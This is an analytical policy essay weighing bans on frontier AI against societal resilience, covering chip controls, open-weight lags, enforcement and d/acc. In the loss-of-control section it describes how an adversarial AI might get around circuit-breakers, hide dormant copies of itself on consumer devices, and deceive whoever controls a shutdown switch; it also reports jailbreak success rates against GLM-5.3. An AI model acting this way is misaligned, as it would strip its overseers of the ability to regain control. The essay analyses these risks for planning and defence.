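Measurements from 2026 support the claim that rivals catch up within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

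These figures may understate how far open models are behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Raschka also counts only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

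A general index can also hide differences in the abilities that matter most for safety. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's AI testing centre, also found a four-month gap in hacking, but a six-month gap in overall ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

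The gap was wider for the hardest part of the work, turning flaws into working exploits. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Open models have since reached the level that caused alarm in the spring. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3, which arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, could also build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but other testers have found much the same ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 broke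 into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from patches that users had not yet received. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched the June version of Mythos on three simulated networks, about five months after that version appeared. Neither model completed the hardest network.

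AISI's July tests don't show that open models can do as much damage in the real world, because the test networks had no defenders fighting back. The institute also warns against using hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

The measurements also come from a period when every developer was free to train. They show that when one company withholds a model, the ability stays scarce for only months. A ban on training would bind the followers too, and might deprive them of stronger models to learn from. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the answers of such models, a practice known as distillation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would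 catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, the next country would probably need a couple of years. So the open-weight gap is strong evidence against restricting one company or country, but much weaker evidence against a ban that all the leading developers observe.

### Encryption, bomb manuals and uranium

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors through which it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the code of one algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

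An encryption algorithm is short enough to fit on a T-shirt, and any computer can run it. A frontier model is far larger, and training one takes thousands of specialised chips. The encryption precedent is therefore a good guide to what happens after a company publishes a model's weights, but not to whether governments could stop the training. Encryption is also mainly protective, so letting it spread was less risky than letting everyone have a model that writes exploits.

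After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Punishing intent rather than information makes sense when the reader still has to do the difficult and dangerous work, but it is less reassuring when an AI agent can do much of that work.

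The history of nuclear non-proliferation supports prohibition more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They stress that non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they attribute its partial success to the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The non-proliferation regime kept the number small even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb.

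A ban that some people evade could still help against misuse of AI, because fewer capable attackers would probably mean fewer attacks. A ban on superintelligence has less room for error. Its advocates believe a single system could kill everyone, so they can tolerate violators only if those violators have too few chips to build one.

### One treaty that worked and one that a signatory secretly broke

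The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful ban on a technology. Its members agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and have eliminated about 99% of them. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, a fund paid for poorer countries to switch, and temporary exemptions covered essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

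Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but set up no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian drug organisation. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and the work needs no rare material comparable to enriched uranium. A country could also hope to gain a military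 advantage by cheating, which a secret supply of refrigerant would not provide.

Advanced AI has something in common with both. Few companies can make the chips for large-scale training, which would make a ban easier to enforce. But the gains from cheating could be enormous. There is also no harmless substitute for superintelligence, though ordinary AI might satisfy much of the demand for it. Research on better algorithms needs few chips, so it looks more like the Soviet programme.

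### Chips as a point of control

At least for now, training the largest AI models depends on advanced chips, a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, although Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments that controlled these companies' sales could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. According to *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of it.

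The bottleneck restricts training much more than use. A person with a downloaded model needs only enough chips to run it, and in AISI's July tests one attempt at the simulated company attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A limit on training also doesn't stop users from improving a finished model by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to other software. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a Chinese open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

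The computing power needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its very uncertain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, is about eleven times higher, yet the two models score almost the same on Epoch's index. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit increasingly capable models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve.

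Where to set the limit depends on what governments want to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations, which would have ruled out Kimi K2.5. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals with a limit of 10²⁷, which is higher than Epoch's estimate for any model it lists. With either limit, developers would know in advance what the law forbids, which they would not with the definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill. The higher limit would still allow every current model that can write exploits, but it could prevent superintelligence if that takes far more computing power than hacking does. Nobody knows whether it does, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a low limit.

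### Finding hidden data centres

The limit chosen strongly affects whether inspectors could catch a violator. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how easily outsiders could find secret data centres of different sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The table shows their findings and how long each site would take to reach the two limits, generously assuming that every chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

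| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | over 300 years | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | A large cooling plant, visible by satellite |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | A site that is difficult to conceal |

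If inspectors could find every site with 10,000 chips or more, they could probably enforce the higher limit for some years. They could not enforce the lower limit that way, because someone with a shipping container of chips could exceed it in four months. This explains one of the strictest rules in the draft treaty, which requires anyone with more than 16 such chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But satellites would not help find such small clusters, so governments would have to use sales records, informants and intelligence work.

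The figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single study, in which a program examined satellite images of known data centres. It found all the centres that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not include sites that someone had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million are not.

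Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones, so a treaty signed sooner would leave fewer untracked chips to find. Delay matters because new capacity is doubling every nine months, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after an inspector found a violation. They also leave out gaming chips, which people might use to get around the rules.

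### Policing research

If researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms, a limit on chips will become less effective. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research, but that ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the advances required the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, which makes them easier to catch at that stage.

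Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures includes rewards for whistleblowers, full-time auditors inside AI companies, automatic review of their code, and sting operations. Some are not ready for use, and a few look weak, such as polygraphs, which have never been shown to be reliable for screening. Enforcement is less hopeless because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, and most people obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but admits that the figure is speculative. The reduction would also matter less once AI systems could do the research, because a violator could copy them instead of recruiting people.

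### The costs of enforcement

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the controls, although they think the present course is riskier in that respect. The research ban would also put scientists who had harmed nobody under surveillance, for instance through monitoring software on their work computers.

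Restrictions on open weights would cause different losses. Companies can run open models on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and outside researchers can study how the models work. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. Mozilla is hardly neutral, since it promotes open-source software and has Kapoor as a senior fellow, but the benefits are real. Some of these benefits don't require frontier models. A limit on computing power would still allow a model small enough to run on a farmer's phone, which a ban on all open weights would prohibit. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

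The effect on competition also depends on the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting AI to a few licensed companies would expose many products to the same flaws, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It would also leave outside researchers without the deep access that safety work requires. This objection is strong against licences that only the largest companies can obtain, but weaker against a training limit that applies to everyone, because such a limit holds back the leaders first and gives others time to catch up.

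### When a restriction fails

Narayanan and Kapoor's most serious objection to nonproliferation is that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

How much this matters depends on how likely the restriction is to fail and how much worse the failure would be. Suppose a restriction would prevent all the damage if it worked, but poor preparation would triple the damage if it failed. The restriction would still reduce expected harm as long as its chance of failing was below one in three. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate neither number. For an ability that open models will match within months, failure is close to certain, and a restriction can do little more than delay the ability's spread. A restriction on training that needs 100,000 chips is much more likely to work.

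A restriction can also work alongside other defences. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview lost much of their value when GLM-5.3 appeared, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but by then Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start on repairs.

An international treaty would also have more than one line of defence, since a violator would have to get past chip records, satellites, inspectors and informants. But the first three all depend on dangerous training requiring large numbers of specialised chips. If someone learned to do it with a few hundred chips, or with gaming computers spread across many homes, all three could fail together. For this reason, Scher suggests that governments may need to ban research on spreading training across many sites. They would then be restricting knowledge to protect their restrictions on hardware, the kind of escalation that Narayanan and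 Kapoor predict.

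## Resilience: what it means and what it consists of

Narayanan and Kapoor hope investing in resilience would spare governments this escalation. But people who agree that society should be resilient to AI can mean very different measures, such as faster software repairs, a stronger free press, or power stations that people can switch off by hand.

### What counts as resilience

Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. Bengio and colleagues divide it into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it, and adapting so that the next one does less damage. Suppose criminals attack a hospital with ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays. The hospital resists if staff have to confirm their identity on a second device before logging in. It absorbs the attack if it can isolate the infected machines and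 keep treating patients with paper records. It recovers by restoring its files from offline copies, and adapts by closing the route the attackers took.

Robustness, redundancy and recovery are narrower ideas than resilience. A robust system keeps working under stress. A hospital network that keeps attackers out is robust, but if one does get in, staff who have never worked without computers will cope badly. Redundancy means having spares, such as a backup server. A spare helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the original, and ransomware that reaches the main server may also reach a backup on the same network. Recovery by itself returns things to how they were. A hospital that restores its old system after a week has recovered, but it turned patients away in the meantime and the same attack would work again.

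A system's resilience also depends on the systems around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

People disagree about how much a resilient society should change. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and transformation, which may replace it. Marchant and Stevens lean towards preservation, since they consider a system resilient if it keeps its core functions and identity through a shock. Unemployment insurance fits that view if people who lose their jobs to AI soon find others. If AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, a society that only coped would preserve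 an arrangement that no longer supported people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to prepare for shocks that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden jump in what attackers can do. In their view, resilience includes making such shocks less likely to cause harm.

### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) gives the most precise account of what a resilient society would do. It traces harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences.

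Governments and companies can intervene before each stage. Before the first two, they can change the AI or limit who gets it, as bans and nonproliferation do. Bernardi and colleagues call intervention before the last three stages adaptation, which reduces the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences if it does.

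Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person. Suppose a criminal uses an AI system that can write convincing messages of this kind in bulk to steal weapon designs from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government could prosecute such crimes visibly enough to deter others.

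Defence deals with the messages that arrive anyway. The company can train its staff and install software that warns them of suspicious messages. It can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the designs, there are remedies. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can discourage engineers from working for the foreign state, which would find the designs hard to use without people who know what the documents leave out. For ordinary financial scams, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the framework, suggests insurance or compensation for victims.

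Some of these measures will stay useful longer than others. Training people to spot suspicious messages becomes less useful as models write more convincing ones, but the approval rule still forces the criminal to deceive two people. Even remedies take preparation, because the false documents must be in place before the theft.

The effects of the stages also multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs £1 million, for an expected loss of £20 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would reduce the loss to an eighth, or £2.5 million. But if AI made attacks so cheap that criminals tried ten times as often, the same three improvements would leave a loss of £25 million. A society can therefore adapt a good deal and still end up worse off than at the start.

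Election manipulation is harder to handle, because the initial harm is a false belief in a voter's mind. Governments can make interference a crime, and social media platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a human. Records of where a photograph or recording came from help people recognise genuine ones. If manipulation succeeds anyway, a government can investigate and, in an extreme case, rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. But it is very hard to establish how many votes a forged recording changed. Defences can also backfire, because a public that has learned to distrust recordings may believe a politician who dismisses a real one as fake.

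Bernardi and colleagues' distinction between restriction and adaptation doesn't match the usual one between prohibition and resilience. A law against a harmful use of AI counts as avoidance, a form of adaptation, because it doesn't restrict the capability or its spread. The EU's bans on particular uses would therefore be adaptation, while Sanders and Casar's ban on building certain systems would not. Bernardi and colleagues also blur the distinction, because their defences against losing control of AI include work to make AI systems act as people wish, which changes the AI itself.

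Adaptation has to continue because both the technology and its misuse keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: identify and assess the risks, find and assess possible responses, and carry out the best ones while measuring whether they work. The results inform the next round. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going.

Bernardi and colleagues take road safety as their model. Although the number of vehicles kept growing, road deaths began to fall around 1970 thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and less tolerance of drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging, but seat belts and airbags are changes to the car, so some of the improvement came from safer products rather than from adaptation. Road safety also took decades to improve, as did measures against smoking after its dangers became widely known, whereas society has only months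 to adapt to open-weight models. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want companies to release frontier models in stages, a restriction that would gain time for adaptation. They also warn that the adaptation cycle may be too slow for harms that become permanent if nobody stops them early.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, partly by whether the measures would still help if they turned out to be wrong about AI:

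1. Protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers and better public understanding of AI.
3. Preparing specific defences and warnings, including early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
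4. Spreading AI and the power to regulate it, through competition, open-weight models, wide access for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, meaning that they will help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Elsewhere in the essay they write that fostering open-source AI would help to govern a normal technology but could unleash an out-of-control superintelligence. They still recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously while preparing to change course.

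Some of these measures are easier to reverse than others. A government can merge its regulators, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, so if the first clear sign of danger came from such a model, it would be too late to change course on that one. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask policymakers to prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions prove false. They reject nonproliferation partly because it fails that test, though by their own account the fourth group can fail it too.

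Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that every policy on open models does harm under some assumption, since restricting them would concentrate power if AI is a normal technology. That is true, but then robustness to error cannot determine which policy to choose. The choice depends on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, and they think nobody can give that a meaningful probability.

Even the third group may bring some regrets, because defenders who adopt AI also come to depend on it. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that trouble could spread between AI and the electricity grid, because AI is becoming essential to managing the grid and data centres cannot run without electricity. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to take over if it fails. Utilities began connecting their systems to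 the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect safeguards to cost far less now than after AI has become part of these systems.

A government could adopt the first three groups and reject the fourth. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics may be willing to go further. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a hostile reply to their essay, objects that a single dangerous model could cause a disaster. But it concedes that their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can hold even if its criticisms are right.

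### How much is known about what works

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defences and argued that it "must become central". They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as only one part of that portfolio.

The funding figures that Bengio and colleagues collected support the charge that resilience is neglected. AISI offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, and a joint fund from Microsoft and OpenAI came to $2 million. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. Underinvestment is unsurprising, because whoever pays for resilience receives only a small share of the benefit.

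Resilience is neglected, but that does not prove that spending more would work. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". The table gives some of their examples, which come from threats that predate AI.

| Function | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Two-step logins; regular searches for weaknesses | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
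| Absorb | Isolation of infected systems while backups run | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine |
| Recover | Restoration from offline copies | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
| Adapt | Incident reports that others can learn from | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |

Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against harms from AI. Bengio and colleagues single out public education, whose value depends on the harm and on the language and circumstances of its audience. A vaccine stockpile is more reliable, because a vaccine works the same way whether or not AI helped to make the pathogen, but the stockpile must include the right vaccine.

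Preparedness is hard to measure. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about it. Energy and data infrastructure, on which other sectors depend, lagged behind the rest. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed actual harm from AI. Outsiders can therefore learn little from such reports about where the weak points are. Most firms may still be prepared, since a company can prepare without telling its shareholders.

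Supporters of resilience can still argue that it makes sense when evidence is scarce. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that governments often cannot estimate how likely or severe an AI harm will be. Governments can still reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to adapt as they learn more. This is an advantage over a permanent ban, which is hard to justify without some idea of how likely disaster is. But a government with a limited budget must choose between, say, vaccines and spare transformers, and Bengio and colleagues note that targeted measures are hard to design when nobody knows which risks matter most. General preparations, such as offline backups and rehearsed emergency plans, are least affected by this uncertainty.

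Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers another reason, drawn from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, failures combine in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to add to such accidents. If so, a country should judge its AI policy by the benefits minus the damage accidents cause. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles incidents better could benefit more overall.

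Jackson's argument concerns the wide range of outcomes between abundance and extinction, including incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars. For these outcomes, the case for resilience barely depends on one's views about superintelligence. The case is much harder to make when the risk is losing control of an advanced AI.

### When the source of harm fights back

Spear phishers also adapt to defences, but they cannot stop the police, courts and insurers from doing their work, as a sufficiently capable AI might. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to apply a remedy, so protection against extinction would depend entirely on avoidance and defence.

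Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Governments could avoid this by limiting automation in critical roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, and defend against it by requiring human approval and audits. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from decision-making roles, much as competition authorities act against companies. This would work only while the agencies still had the power to do so and did not depend on the same AI for advice.

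*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the more extreme cases. It uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. The July attack on Hugging Face does not meet this definition. If regaining control is impossible, no emergency plan can help, so the only useful preparation is prevention. If it is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether an AI is deliberately resisting.

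Many AI systems might accidentally cause harm by reacting to one another faster than people can follow. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. An adversarial AI would try to get around circuit-breakers, so people would have to escalate, perhaps by isolating a single data centre, then shutting down parts of the cloud and the internet, and as a last resort cutting off electricity. Cutting off electricity could itself be a catastrophe, because it would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

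Containing the AI would not end the danger either, because it might have hidden dormant copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitored the news and reactivated them once people relaxed the emergency measures. People would have to eliminate this threat before restoring services, and the shutdown would do more damage the longer that took.

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of resilience. The first is meant to ensure that humans can regain control of AI, by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. For instance, robots might stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and power stations might have manual shutdown switches that no hacker could disable. The second prepares society for the emergency measures by securing supplies of food, medicine and power.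 Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people will be able to eat during it.

The case for the second kind is stronger, because the same supplies would help in a war or a pandemic. The first depends on assumptions that nobody can test yet. Gruetzemacher's examples depend on today's secure systems withstanding a superintelligence, and an AI that could not disable a switch might still persuade or deceive the person in charge of the switch. Gruetzemacher recognises the danger of persuasion and suggests regulating equipment that a rogue AI could use, such as machines for engineering pathogens.

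Gruetzemacher also expects strong defences to deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is possible, but the AI might equally hide and wait for a better opportunity. The framework does not explain how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, which is a serious gap because no leader should cut off a country's electricity on a guess. Gruetzemacher presents resilience as more politically practical than slowing AI down. This is plausible for food stocks, but much less so for compulsory controls on every robot. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many such measures might achieve little unless countries adopted them worldwide, in which case resilience would need much the same international agreement as a ban.

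### The need for competent government

Resilience requires many institutions to do their part. According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the government would have to pass laws, provide money, get its agencies to work together, build early-warning systems and quickly tell everyone from hospitals to small businesses how to protect themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well, and they blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures. They suspect that restrictions appeal to people partly because the president can sometimes impose them alone and because they place the burden on the companies that create the risk. They would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, because the country will need it for other technologies too.

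The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that Britain, like the United States, is also underprepared. It has dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, but most are not coordinated with each other. Existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, whereas a power cut, a cyberattack and a shortage of medicine could all happen together. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics, and its last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. People would need supplies like these during the shutdowns Gruetzemacher describes.

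Bans also need competent government, to keep track of chips and inspect data centres, but the two approaches fail in different ways. A half-finished resilience programme still does some good, since a hospital with offline copies of its records is better off even if the next hospital has none. A ban on training might do very little if half the leading developers ignored it. Some resilience measures also depend on wide participation, since one DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders can undo much of the others' work. Money alone may not reach the places that need it most. Narayanan and Kapoor mention schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have too few security staff to act on a warning.

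## Defensive capacity and the balance between attack and defence

Better technology could make up for some of this staff shortage. A hospital with two technicians is easier to protect if its software has few flaws and installs its own updates. Whether society can count on such improvements depends largely on whether AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known proposal for favouring defensive technology comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In a 2023 essay on techno-optimism, he agreed with enthusiasts that delaying technology usually does great harm, but made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thought might cause human extinction. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in which people develop technology quickly but favour whatever makes it easier to protect than to destroy, and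 avoid concentrating control in a few hands.

Buterin distinguishes four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines. Cyber defence protects computers, for example with browsers that isolate a malicious website from the rest of the machine. Information defence helps people judge what is true, for example through Community Notes on the social network X, which displays corrections that users with opposing political views find helpful. Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence because everyone can agree that a person who breaks into a bank account is the attacker, whereas people often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods.

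Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines an outbreak in 2042. Filtered air already slows the virus, and pocket devices detect it in a room. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. That is enough to end the outbreak within two months, without a lockdown.

The absence of a lockdown matters because the argument is about politics as well as safety. Buterin believes free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, people either live with constant danger or submit to a protector who may never give up power. He therefore wants defences that work even if the people in charge, or the most powerful AIs, turn out to be bad.

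The claim about safety is more convincing than the claim about freedom. North Korea is very hard to attack, but its people are not free. Technology that protects a country from outsiders may also strengthen a dictator at home. Buterin's preference for tools that individuals own and control partly meets this objection, since an air tester or an encrypted phone also protects its owner against the government. But he acknowledges that avoiding central control rules out many of the usual ways of making money from these tools, and he spends much of the 2025 essay on new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone.

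### Restrictions Buterin would accept

Buterin found one objection to the 2023 essay especially compelling. If superintelligence is only about six years away, society has no time to build all these defences, so somebody must also slow down the dangerous technology. The 2025 essay sets out the regulation he would support if that were true.

He is wary of rules that fit only today's AI. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

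Buterin's first choice is liability, mainly for the people who use an AI, because they decide what it does. Since many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. He also makes the less familiar suggestion that the owners of any equipment an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe should be liable. Every power company and laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure its machines.

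If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that let them run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt an army while stopping everyone else. Developers could carry on as usual until one of the bodies withheld its signature.

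Chips already sold would lack the component. But if computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, those chips will make up only a tenth of the total after two and a half years, and switching off the newer ones would then achieve the 90% cut. More seriously, an all-or-nothing pause would also switch off the AI that defenders were using to repair software or design vaccines, perhaps when they needed it most. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier.

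### Why there is no single balance

The offence-defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars such as Robert Jervis asked whether it was easier to seize territory than to hold it. One way to measure the balance is to compare costs. If stopping an attack costs ten times as much as mounting it, the attacker has the advantage.

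The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in the journal *International Security* in 2017 that cyberspace has no overall balance between attack and defence. The costs to each side depend on who is attacking whom, what they want and how well they organise their work. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. By contrast, a gang that sends the same ransomware to thousands of small firms spends almost nothing on each, so an average of the two cases would not help anyone decide what to protect.

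The balance can also change over time. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens when both sides invest more in finding software flaws. The extra investment helped attackers at first and defenders later.

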